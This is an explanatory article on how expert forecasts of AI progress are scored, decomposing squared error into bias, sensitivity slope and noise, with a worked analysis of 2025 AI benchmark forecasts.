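# Bias, overreaction and noise in expert forecasts of AI progress

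## What experts forecast about AI, and how a forecast is scored

Forecasts of AI progress are predictions about what AI systems will be able to do by some future date, and about the money, harm or public attention that will follow. Surveys of AI specialists on these questions go back at least to 2009. Academic researchers, professional forecasters and interested amateurs have answered them since, mostly with numbers, which anyone can check later.

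Researchers have only recently begun to check AI forecasts against what happened. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, count a shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. A forecast resolves when its date arrives and someone establishes what happened. The most ambitious forecasts, such as the year machines will match people at everything, may take decades to resolve. But enough of the many short-range forecasts about AI have now resolved for researchers to study what kinds of errors forecasters made, as well as how large the errors were.

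### Four kinds of forecast

Some questions are about the year in which AI will reach a milestone. The longest-running source of answers is a survey of researchers who publish at leading AI venues, run by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four rounds, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method that her team keeps the wording almost identical from round to round, so that a change in the answers is unlikely to come from a change in the questions.

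The best-known forecast is for "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the 2023 respondents gave it a 50% chance of being feasible by 2047. Half of the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, and the average crossed 50% in 2047. The error in such a forecast can't be measured until the milestone arrives. If it hasn't arrived by 2050, we will know only that 2047 was at least three years too early.

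Forecasts of benchmark scores can be checked much sooner. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a rule for marking them, so a system that solves 400 out of 500 problems scores 80%. Forecasters predict the best score that any AI system will have reached by a stated date. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his group set up a contest of this kind on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* reports that entrants predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. The two most prominent benchmarks were MATH and MMLU. His follow-up, *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, describes MATH as a set of free-response problems from maths contests and MMLU as a set of multiple-choice exams ranging from high school to postgraduate level.

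Most of the examples below come from a later survey with more varied questions. AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers about AI, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) gives the exact questions. The organisers ran a new edition for 2026. One question was about OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer chores such as adding page numbers to a document. The best AI system at the time scored 24.5%, and computer science students scored 72.4%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 60%.

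A median forecast is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. If five people answer 40, 50, 60, 75 and 95, the median is 60 and the mean is 64. If the highest answer were 100 instead, the median would stay at 60 but the mean would rise to 65. In the AI Digest survey, each person's answer was itself meant as a median, a value that the outcome was as likely to exceed as to fall short of. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* therefore describes the group figure as the median of each forecaster's median.

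For other questions, forecasters give the probability that something will happen by a certain date. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would report, by the end of 2025, a system that reached "medium" or higher for cybersecurity on its own four-level risk scale. The median answer was 60%, and OpenAI did report one. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, has many questions about AI, including some on the arrival of artificial general intelligence and one on when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) notes that such sites run tournaments on many subjects and score their users on accuracy.

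The last kind of question is about a real-world quantity, such as sales, electricity use or public opinion. AI Digest's respondents forecast the combined annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Their median forecast was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's review of the survey results, *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

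### Who counts as an expert

The word "expert" covers at least two sorts of skill. Grace and her co-authors say their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may lack general forecasting skill. Superforecasters have the opposite profile, having earned the name through accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines them as people who either placed in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency, or had a very accurate record on the website Good Judgment Open. Some writers use the term more loosely. When Steinhardt called the forecaster Eli Lifland a superforecaster, Lifland replied that he was not one in the trademarked sense.

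Two projects of the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject experts the same questions. In the first, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 169 participants forecast long-term risks to humanity, including AI, between June and October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they went through four stages and had incentives both to be accurate and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts, which is why the name includes "persuasion". Thirty-eight of the near-term questions had resolved by mid-2025, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers those.

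The institute's second project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025. It questions AI scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, policy researchers and superforecasters in waves. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the fifth wave came out in February 2026.

AI Digest's 421 respondents are experts in a looser sense. Most were recruited through the website's posts on X and its newsletter. Epoch AI found that 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and that four in five of those had five years of it or less. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, compared with 2047 for Grace's researchers. Although the two surveys were about a year apart, the difference is large enough that findings about one group's errors may not apply to the other.

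### From a forecast to a score

The signed error is the forecast minus the outcome. On OSWorld, the median forecast was 60 and the best score at the end of 2025 was 72.6, so the signed error was −12.6 points. For a capability score, a negative error means the forecasters expected too little progress. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, the same forecasters expected 88 and the outcome was 80.9, an error of +7.1 points.

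The average of those two errors is −2.75, which is small only because they partly cancel. Squaring the errors removes their signs and gives 158.8 and 50.4, which average to 104.6. This average is called the mean squared error. Its square root gives a typical miss in the original units, about 10 points. Epoch AI did not publish these averages, but they follow from its figures.

Squaring also makes large misses count for much more than small ones. A miss of 20 points adds as much to the score as four misses of 10. This makes the score sensitive to which figure the organisers accept as the outcome. Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. The correction doubled the error from 6.3 points to 12.6, and so quadrupled the squared error from 39.7 to 158.8.

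Squared errors can only be averaged sensibly when they share a scale. Forecast errors may be in years, percentage points or dollars, so the error of −$14.4 billion on the revenue question can't be directly combined with the 12.6-point error on OSWorld. An analyst has to average each kind of question separately or convert them to a common scale first, for instance by expressing the revenue forecast as 53% of the outcome.

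Scoring medians this way can make a forecaster look biased when she has made no mistake. Suppose she thinks revenue is equally likely to be $10 billion, $16 billion or $40 billion. Her median is $16 billion, but the forecast that minimises her expected squared error is the mean, $22 billion. If she is right about the odds and gives her median on many questions like this one, her forecasts will be too low on average. The effect is largest for quantities that could turn out far above the median, such as revenue, and weaker for a score that cannot go above 100%.

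For yes-or-no questions, the squared error is called the Brier score. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The answer to the OpenAI cybersecurity question was yes, so a forecast of 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If the answer had been no, the same forecast would have scored 0.36. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and a person who forecasts 50% on every question always gets 0.25.

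Even good forecasters do not score zero. If ten events each have a true probability of 60% and six of them happen, a forecaster who says 60% every time scores 0.16 on six questions and 0.36 on four, for an average of 0.24. That is barely better than the 0.25 earned by always saying 50%, even though nobody could have known more. A forecaster who said 90% each time would do worse, averaging 0.33. Statisticians call this kind of scoring rule "proper", meaning that people get their best expected score by stating what they believe.

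An average score based on only a few questions can change a lot with one resolution. AI Digest had two further questions about OpenAI's risk scale with a usable answer. The median forecasts were 65% for the one on model autonomy and 30% for the one on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and Epoch AI resolved both as yes. Including the earlier question, the three Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% on every question. But OpenAI had changed its risk framework partway through the year, and in May 2025 Binksmith and his co-authors expected to declare the third question ambiguous. Without it, the average is 0.14, much better than forecasting 50% on every question. This difference reflects the small number of questions more than the forecasters' skill.

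Each of these scores ignores some of the information a forecaster may have supplied. Squared error on a point forecast, a single predicted value, ignores the range the forecaster thought likely, so "60, give or take 2" and "60, give or take 30" get the same score. Steinhardt's entrants gave whole probability distributions, so he could also check how often the outcome fell inside that range.

### Why "experts were wrong" is too coarse

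A mean squared error measures how far off a group's forecasts were, but it is very little help in deciding what the group should do next. Suppose two panels forecast the same four benchmarks.

| Outcome | Panel A forecast | Panel A error | Panel B forecast | Panel B error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | −10 | 30 | +10 |
| 40 | 30 | −10 | 30 | −10 |
| 60 | 50 | −10 | 50 | −10 |
| 80 | 70 | −10 | 90 | +10 |

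Every squared error in the table is 100, so both panels have a mean squared error of 100. Panel A has a constant bias, and adding 10 points to each of its forecasts reduces its error to zero. Adding 10 points to each of Panel B's forecasts changes its errors to +20, 0, 0 and +20, which doubles its mean squared error to 200.

Panel B would benefit from more people. Suppose its errors are noise, with each forecaster 10 points too high or too low at random and independently of the others. The average of four such forecasters has an expected squared error of 100 ÷ 4 = 25, because their errors tend to offset one another. Adding members who share Panel A's bias would not improve its average, because the average of forty people who are all 10 points low is also 10 points low.

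Forecast errors can take forms other than lean and scatter. A third panel might have forecast 10, 30, 70 and 90 for the same benchmarks. Its errors are −10, −10, +10 and +10, which average to zero as Panel B's do, but its low forecasts are too low and its high ones too high. This panel has spotted real differences between the benchmarks and exaggerated them. Adding a constant to its forecasts would increase the mean squared error, and adding members who exaggerate in the same way would not reduce it. Moving each forecast 30% of the way towards 50 gives 22, 36, 64 and 78, and cuts the mean squared error from 100 to 10.

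## How squared error splits into bias, sensitivity and noise

The panel that exaggerated the differences between benchmarks cut its mean squared error from 100 to 10 by moving every forecast 30% of the way towards 50. The 30% comes from a regression, which fits the straight line that best predicts one set of numbers from another. Regressing the four outcomes on the panel's forecasts gives a slope of 0.7, so when the panel forecast one benchmark 10 points above another, the real gap was about 7 points. Shrinking the forecast differences to 0.7 of their size is therefore the best straight-line correction, and it leaves an error of 10.

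Economists developed this method on forecasts of national economies. The Dutch econometrician Henri Theil did much of the early work at the Central Planning Bureau in The Hague, where he worked from 1952 to 1955 (Theil, *Econometric Research in the Early 1950s*, 1990). He plotted forecasts against outcomes and drew a diagonal "line of perfect forecasts", where every point would lie if the forecaster were always right. In *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969) added a regression line to the same plot and used the distance between the two lines to divide the mean squared error into three parts. They acknowledged a large debt to Theil. Economists now call their regression the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression.

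### The derivation

Let f be a forecaster's answers to a set of questions and y the outcomes. The variance of the forecasts, var(f), is their average squared difference from their mean, so it measures how widely they spread. The covariance, cov(f, y), is the average product of each forecast's difference from the mean forecast and the matching outcome's difference from the mean outcome. It is positive when high forecasts tend to go with high outcomes.

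Two more quantities follow from these. The sensitivity slope is the slope of the line when outcomes are regressed on forecasts:

β = cov(f, y) ÷ var(f)

The other is r, the correlation. Its square is the share of the variation in outcomes that the regression line accounts for:

r² = cov(f, y)² ÷ (var(f) × var(y))

The derivation starts from a fact about any set of numbers: the average of their squares equals the square of their average plus their variance. For the errors, f − y, this gives

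MSE = (mean f − mean y)² + var(f − y)

The variance of a difference expands in the usual way:

var(f − y) = var(f) − 2cov(f, y) + var(y)

By the definition of the slope, cov(f, y) is the same as β·var(f), so

var(f − y) = var(f) − 2β·var(f) + var(y)

Adding β²·var(f) and subtracting it again changes nothing, but it lets the terms regroup:

var(f − y) = (1 − 2β + β²)·var(f) + var(y) − β²·var(f)

The bracket is (1 − β)². The last term, β²·var(f), equals r²·var(y), because both are cov(f, y)² ÷ var(f). Putting the pieces together gives

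MSE = (mean f − mean y)² + (1 − β)²·var(f) + (1 − r²)·var(y)

The first term is the square of the bias. The second is zero when β is 1 and grows as β moves away from 1. A slope below 1 means the forecasts are too far apart, which is the pattern overreaction produces, and a slope above 1 means they are too close together, as in underreaction. The third term is the residual. The formula holds exactly however the forecaster thinks, as long as the forecasts are not all identical, the outcomes are not all identical, and the variances are calculated by dividing by the number of questions.

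The direction of the regression matters. In *Forecasting in its Relation to Government Policy-Making* (1960), Theil examined 134 Dutch forecasts of 23 economic variables and found that predicted changes were on average 70% of the actual ones. This does not by itself show underreaction, because Theil regressed forecasts on outcomes, and a slope below 1 is normal in that direction even for a good forecaster. When β, the slope of outcomes on forecasts, is exactly 1, the reverse slope equals r², so someone whose forecasts account for 70% of the variation in outcomes will appear to predict only 70% of each change. Mincer and Zarnowitz showed that unbiased forecasts with the correct slope underestimate changes. Some of what moves outcomes is unforeseeable, so forecasts should vary less than outcomes. Mincer and Zarnowitz regressed outcomes on forecasts because forecasts come first and are what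 a user has to work with.

Theil's work also led to a rival split, which some statistical software still reports. It has the same bias term but compares the spread of the forecasts directly with the spread of the outcomes. The Economics Network's *Forecast Evaluation using Theil's Inequality Coefficients* shows that this can mislead, using an example in which ten outcomes alternate between −1 and 1 and a forecaster answers 0 every time but the last. The rival split attributes 96% of the squared error to a mismatch in spread, while the regression version attributes 9% to the slope and almost all the rest to the residual. In 1973, the economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold argued for the regression version on the ground that even the best possible forecast can vary less than the thing it predicts.

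### Four forecasters and the same four outcomes

Suppose the best scores on four benchmarks turn out to be 20, 40, 60 and 80. Their mean is 50 and their variance is 500. Four people made forecasts.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | β | Bias term | Slope term | Residual | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10, 30, 50, 70 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Ben | 35, 45, 55, 65 | 2 | 0 | 125 | 0 | 125 |
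| Cleo | 14, 38, 62, 86 | 0.83 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Dan | 30, 30, 70, 70 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Ben's row shows how the arithmetic works. His forecasts and the outcomes both average 50, so he has no bias. His forecasts differ from their mean by −15, −5, 5 and 15, which gives a variance of (225 + 25 + 25 + 225) ÷ 4 = 125. The outcomes differ from their mean by −30, −10, 10 and 30, which gives a variance of 500. Multiplying each forecast's deviation by the matching outcome's gives 450, 50, 50 and 450, which average 250. His slope is therefore 250 ÷ 125 = 2, and his r² is 250² ÷ (125 × 500) = 1. His whole error comes from the slope term, (1 − 2)² × 125 = 125, because he ranked the benchmarks perfectly but his forecasts differed by only half as much as the outcomes did.

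Ana, Ben and Cleo could each have cut their squared error to zero with a simple rule. Ana needed to add 10 points to every forecast, Ben to double each forecast's distance from 50, and Cleo to cut that distance by a sixth. Dan was 10 points too high on two benchmarks and 10 too low on the other two. His errors were unrelated to his forecasts, so no straight-line rule would have helped him.

The slope term can account for most of the squared error even when the slope is close to 1, because the term also depends on how widely the forecasts vary. Mincer and Zarnowitz compared several groups' forecasts of US gross national product from 1953 to 1963. Two of the groups had typical misses of similar size, $8.8 billion and $7.9 billion. The first group's squared error was 28% bias, 14% slope and 58% residual. The second group's was 5% bias, 55% slope and 41% residual, even though its slope was 0.925.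 National product grew so much over the decade that the forecasts varied widely, so a small departure from 1 added a lot to the squared error.

The slope also depends on whether the analyst looks at levels or changes. When Mincer and Zarnowitz recast the same forecasts as changes from the previous year, the two groups' slopes fell from 0.96 and 0.925 to 0.75 and 0.77. Part of the fall came from errors in the previous year's figures, which forecasters knew only roughly at the time. But the slope can fall even with perfect data. Suppose Cleo's four benchmarks had started the year at 10, 30, 50 and 70, and all rose by 10 points, while she forecast rises of 4, 8, 12 and 16. Her errors are the same as before, so her mean squared error is still 20, but her slope is now zero because she predicted different gains and the actual gains were all equal. Anyone who reports a sensitivity slope for benchmark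 forecasts should therefore say whether it is for scores or for gains.

### What the residual contains

Dan's residual of 100 has at least two possible explanations. He may have made no mistake, because the evidence available to him supported exactly the forecasts he gave and the 10-point misses came from events nobody could have foreseen, such as a laboratory deciding in the summer to concentrate on one benchmark and neglect another. Or perhaps the evidence supported forecasts of 20, 40, 60 and 80, and he haphazardly misjudged each benchmark by 10 points, so his whole error was avoidable. His forecasts and the outcomes are the same in both cases, so you can't tell from those eight numbers which explanation is true.

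Mincer and Zarnowitz recognised this limit and declined to call a forecaster optimal merely for having no bias and a slope of 1, because such a forecaster may still have ignored useful information. In the extreme case, a forecaster answers 50 for all four benchmarks. She has no bias, and her slope can't be calculated because her forecasts don't vary. Her mean squared error of 500 counts entirely as residual. If she had moved slightly in the right direction, to 49, 49.7, 50.3 and 51, nearly all of her error would count as underreaction.

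Separating noise from bad luck takes more data. Juodis and Kučinskas (2023), in *Quantifying noise in survey expectations*, split an individual's mean squared error into four parts: constant bias, over- or underreaction to particular developments, noise, and irreducible error from unforeseeable events. Their method needs forecasts from the same people over many rounds. It estimates how each person usually responds to the developments that move everyone's forecasts and counts the unexplained part of each forecast as noise. They point out that a single round can't show whether two people read the evidence differently or are just erratic.

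Juodis and Kučinskas estimate that noise accounts for 10% to 30% of the mean squared error in professional economists' inflation forecasts, about as much as bias. Some of that noise may be measurement error, from vague questions or from people failing to put their beliefs into numbers. Their estimate of noise uses only forecasts, so an analyst with enough rounds of AI forecasts could measure the noise in them before any of the questions resolve, though measuring the irreducible part of the error would still require outcomes.

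Even careful forecasters can be noisy in this sense. Broomell and Kane (2020), in *Applications of the bias–variance decomposition to human forecasting*, propose treating a person's beliefs like a statistical model fitted to noisy data. Two equally careful forecasters who happened to learn from different examples would disagree, and part of that disagreement would be noise.

A split based on too few questions makes the residual look too small. A straight line passes through any two points, so with two questions the residual is always zero. The AI Digest forecasts for OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified, for example, give a slope of (80.9 − 72.6) ÷ (88 − 60) = 0.30. Of the mean squared error of 104.6, the bias term is 7.6 and the slope term is 97.0. The slope term is 93% of the total, but this doesn't show that 93% of the forecasters' error was overreaction, because with only two questions the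 effect of any unforeseeable event is counted as bias or slope. Mincer and Zarnowitz advised testing whether a measured bias or slope is larger than chance would produce, since even faultless forecasts will show some of both in a limited sample.

### Noise that looks like overreaction

Some of the noise lowers the slope instead of ending up in the residual, so a forecaster who is merely erratic can appear to overreact.

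Suppose a forecaster's considered judgements have the right spread across questions, with a variance of 100 and a slope of 1. When she writes down each answer, she adds a random error with a variance of 50, unrelated to her judgement or to the outcome. Her written forecasts now have a variance of 150, but their covariance with the outcomes is still 100. The slope therefore drops to 100 ÷ 150 = 0.67, the same as if she had exaggerated every difference by half.

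The random errors raise her mean squared error by 50. The slope term accounts for (1 − 0.67)² × 150 = 16.7 of this, and the residual for the other 33.3. An analyst who treated the residual as the whole of the noise would mistake a third of it for overreaction.

Cole (1969), in *Data Errors and Forecasting Accuracy*, applied the general algebra to a practical case. Economists often extrapolate from first official estimates of national product, which later turn out to be wrong. Cole showed that random errors in those estimates can lower a forecast's slope from 1 to below 1 and also increase the residual. In simple extrapolations of US national product, using the early figures instead of the revised ones raised the typical miss by between 12% and nearly 40%. Random errors in the recorded outcomes also add to the residual but don't change the slope, so a few benchmark results recorded slightly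 too high or too low would not by themselves make forecasters look as if they had overreacted.

Noise also lowered the slope of Panel B from the earlier comparison. Its slope is 0.83, the same as Cleo's, even though the panel's errors were unrelated to the outcomes. Of the panel's mean squared error of 100, 16.7 is in the slope term and 83.3 is in the residual.

Psychologists have argued for decades over a similar effect in probability judgements. One line of research found people overconfident and another found them underconfident. Erev et al. (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, argued that random error can produce both findings from the same judgements, depending on whether the researcher starts from the judgements or from the true probabilities. Harvey (1997) objected that people who attribute overconfidence to random error seem to be using the word for something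 other than what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain. That objection is fair if the aim is to understand how a forecaster thinks. Someone who only wants to use her forecasts can shrink them by the measured slope whichever explanation is right, but averaging them with other people's forecasts would reduce only the noise.

That difference suggests testing whether averaging several people's forecasts raises the slope. The table compares a group whose members each have the noise just described with a group whose members all exaggerate the warranted differences by half.

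| Forecasters averaged | β with independent noise | β with shared overreaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.98 | 0.67 |

Averaging five forecasters' predictions reduces the noise variance from 50 to 10 and raises the slope to 100 ÷ 110 = 0.91. In the other group, the slope stays at 0.67 however many predictions are averaged.

Averaging the forecasts of a real group may not remove all the noise, partly because people can share noise. Juodis and Kučinskas give the example of a forecaster whose view of the economy depends on whether his football team won. Averaging removes this effect if everyone supports a different team, but not if they all support the same one. *Noise in Expectations* (de Silva and Thesmar, 2021) found a similar pattern in stock analysts' forecasts of company earnings. Noise was smaller when more analysts covered a company, but it did not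 fall to zero even with very many of them.

The other complication is that people know different things. Suppose a benchmark score depends equally on new chips and new training methods, which vary independently. One forecaster knows only about the chips and another only about the methods, and each responds correctly to what she knows, so each has a slope of 1. Their average gives each piece of news only half the weight it deserves, so it has a slope of 2 and underreacts even though neither forecaster does. *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025) summarises a large economics literature that finds this contrast in practice, with individuals overreacting to their own news and average forecasts underreacting to news about the whole economy. The review *Forecasting* (2020) describes the slope for an average of partly informed forecasters as falling below 1,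 but when outcomes are regressed on the average, as here, the slope is above 1.

A slope that rises with averaging could therefore reflect noise, scattered knowledge, or both. If the slope stays well below 1 even in the average of a large group, the members share either a tendency to exaggerate or the same noise.

### The same idea for probabilities

Forecasts of yes-or-no events have a split of their own. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published it in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), and weather forecasters have used it ever since. It divides the Brier score as follows:

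Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration, which Murphy called reliability, measures how far the stated probabilities are from the frequencies that followed. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, and it has a minus sign because higher resolution lowers the squared error. Uncertainty depends only on the events. It equals p(1 − p), where p is the share of events that happened, and is largest when half of them did.

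Murphy's derivation was long, but Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a short one that needs only three Brier scores. Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities for ten AI milestones. She gives five of them an 80% chance, and three of those happen. She gives the other five a 20% chance, and one happens. Her Brier score is 0.22.

If each of her probabilities is replaced with how often the events she gave that probability actually happened, the 80% forecasts become 60%, the 20% forecasts stay at 20%, and her score improves to 0.20. If she had known only that four of the ten events would happen and had said 40% every time, she would have scored 0.24.

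Calibration is her actual score minus her recalibrated score, 0.22 − 0.20 = 0.02. Resolution is the score of the 40% forecasts minus her recalibrated score, 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04. Uncertainty is the score of the 40% forecasts, 0.24. The formula gives 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22, which is her actual score.

The three-term split from earlier gives the same result for these ten questions. Her forecasts average 50% and the events happened 40% of the time, so the bias term is 0.01. The slope is 0.67, and the slope term is also 0.01. The bias and slope terms add up to the calibration term of 0.02, and the residual of 0.20 equals uncertainty minus resolution. The match is exact because she used only two probabilities, and a straight line can pass through both frequencies. With more probabilities, calibration also includes errors that a straight line would miss, such as being right at 20% and 80% but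 wrong at 50%.

In both versions, the practical distinction is between errors a rule could fix and errors it couldn't. Zhu and Ebert, specialists in checking weather forecasts, explain that statistical adjustment can in principle always correct calibration but cannot improve resolution. If a forecaster gives the same probability to events that will happen and events that won't, replacing that probability with another does not help anyone tell them apart.

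Murphy's split works best when a forecaster uses a few probabilities many times each. The three AI Digest questions about OpenAI's risk scale each had a different median forecast, so each probability appears only once. If all three count as yes, the event happened every time at every probability. Uncertainty and resolution are then both zero, and the entire Brier score of 0.26 counts as poor calibration, although three questions are too few to support that conclusion.

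Analysts usually handle this by grouping nearby probabilities, for example everything from 60% to 70%. Siegert notes that the three terms may then not add up to the original score, though taking differences between scores, as above, avoids the mismatch. He also mentions smoother recalibration methods that are less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. That risk remains even with larger samples. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that a split calculated on past forecasts overestimates how well they could have scored after recalibration, because the recalibration rule is fitted to the same outcomes used to judge it.

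### Overreaction across questions and over time

Cleo's overreaction is across questions, meaning that her forecasts for different benchmarks at a single moment were too far apart. People more often use the word when a forecaster changes her mind too much over time in response to news. Economists usually look for that kind of overreaction by checking whether forecast revisions predict later errors.

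A forecaster can have one without the other. Suppose Dan first answered the four questions in January, with forecasts of 10, 50, 50 and 90, then revised them in June to the 30, 30, 70 and 70 in the table.

| Outcome | January forecast | June forecast | Dan's revision | Revision needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 30 | +20 | +10 |
| 40 | 50 | 30 | −20 | −10 |
| 60 | 50 | 70 | +20 | +10 |
| 80 | 90 | 70 | −20 | −10 |

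The forecaster made every revision in the right direction but twice as large as it should have been, so halving his revisions would have made every forecast perfect. This is a clear case of overreaction over time, but his June forecasts have a slope of exactly 1, and all their error falls in the residual term of the three-term split.

Noise can also look like this kind of overreaction. Frank, Gao and Yang (2023), in *Behavioral Machine Learning?*, applied the standard test of revisions to company earnings forecasts made by machine-learning programs. At a two-year horizon, the programs appeared to overreact strongly. In the paper's model, the pattern comes from noisy data. Even a sensible statistical method moves its forecast towards a misleading figure, and the forecast then turns out to have moved too far.

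Conversely, if Cleo made her four forecasts in January and never revised them, she could not have overreacted to anything that happened during the year. Her forecasts were still too far apart when she made them.

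## A worked split: 421 forecasters on AI benchmarks in 2025

The AI Digest survey for the end of 2025 has just enough matching forecasts and outcomes to try the three-part split on real predictions about AI. Binksmith and colleagues opened the survey while people were arguing over whether AI progress was about to stall. About half the questions covered benchmarks related to AI research, and the rest covered risks, revenue and public opinion. Respondents could skip any question, and between 345 and 380 answered each benchmark question. As a group, they expected fast and dangerous progress. According to Epoch AI, three-quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

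Each benchmark question came with the best score so far, and many respondents extrapolated from it. Some of these scores were already out of date or soon became so. In December 2024, partway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3, a new model with a reported score of about 24% on FrontierMath, a set of several hundred extremely hard maths problems. The previous best was 2%. The organisers added the new score to the survey. On Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, they gave respondents a best score of 35%. The US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with an earlier OpenAI model, o1, but the organisers did not know this at the time. The AI Futures Project, which helped run the survey, ranked 413 forecasters at the end. Of these, 138 had answered before the o3 announcement and 275 after it.

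| Benchmark | Starting score first shown | Median forecast | Outcome | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20.0 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |

RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making code run faster. A system scores 0 if it does no better than the code it was given, 1 if it matches a strong human solution, and above 1 if it beats that solution. Because this scale is so different from a percentage, the RE-Bench error can't be averaged with the others. The forecast also looks a little more accurate than it was. The outcome of 1.13 came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if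 anyone had tested them.

### The split in percentage points

Epoch AI did not publish a split of these errors, but its figures are enough to calculate one for the four percentage benchmarks. The average signed error is

(7.1 − 20 − 12.6 − 0.7) ÷ 4 = −6.55 points

so the forecasts were too low on average. The squared errors are 50.4, 400, 158.8 and 0.5, which gives a mean squared error of 152.4 and a typical miss of about 12 points. Cybench alone accounts for two-thirds of the total.

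The bias term is 6.55² = 42.9. The forecasts have a variance of 290.75 and a covariance with the outcomes of 231.2, so the sensitivity slope is 231.2 ÷ 290.75 = 0.795 and the slope term is (1 − 0.795)² × 290.75 = 12.2. The outcomes have a variance of 281.1 and r² is 0.654, so the residual is (1 − 0.654) × 281.1 = 97.3. Bias makes up 28% of the mean squared error, the slope term 8% and the residual 64%.

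So even with hindsight, a straight-line correction could have removed only about a third of the squared error. The best such rule multiplies every forecast by 0.795 and adds 19.4 points. It improves the Cybench and OSWorld forecasts, but it moves the FrontierMath forecast from 40% to 51%, when the outcome was 40.7%. It also slightly raises the SWE-bench Verified forecast, which was already too high.

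### Scores or gains

A slope of 0.80 suggests that the forecasters had a fairly good idea of how the benchmarks would differ, but the starting scores made some of the differences easy to predict. SWE-bench Verified started at 55% and FrontierMath at 2%, so anyone could have guessed which would finish higher. Subtracting the starting scores shows how well the forecasters predicted the year's progress.

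| Benchmark | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.0 | 25.9 |
| Cybench | 27.0 | 47.0 |
| OSWorld | 35.5 | 48.1 |
| FrontierMath | 38.0 | 38.7 |

The errors are the same as before, so the mean squared error is still 152.4 and bias is still 28% of it, but the slope drops from 0.80 to −0.42. The forecasters expected Cybench to gain least, and it gained almost the most. The slope term rises to 22% of the mean squared error, and the residual falls to 50%. If the forecasters had applied their average predicted gain of 33.4 points to every benchmark, their mean squared error would have been only 121.7.

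This result depends heavily on the starting scores. According to Binksmith and colleagues, the best score on SWE-bench Verified by the end of December 2024 was 62%. They did not count o3's reported 71.7%, because OpenAI had given the model five attempts at each problem. With starting scores of 62% on SWE-bench Verified, 45% on Cybench and 24% on FrontierMath, the predicted gains become 26, 17, 35.5 and 16 points, and the actual gains become 18.9, 37, 48.1 and 16.7. The slope is then 0.98, and the slope term almost disappears. Predicting an equal gain for every benchmark would now have given a mean squared error of 212, which is higher than the forecasters' error.

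The forecasters did not foresee which benchmarks would gain most over the scores they first saw, but they were much better at predicting gains over the best scores at the end of 2024. Neither set of starting scores is clearly the right one, because the median forecast combines people who saw the old scores with people who saw the new ones.

### The same forecasts in log-odds

The calculations so far treat a percentage point as the same amount of progress anywhere on a benchmark, which is questionable near the top. Improving from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of a system's failures, while improving from 90% to 95% removes half. Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), allow for this by stretching the scale near 0% and 100%.

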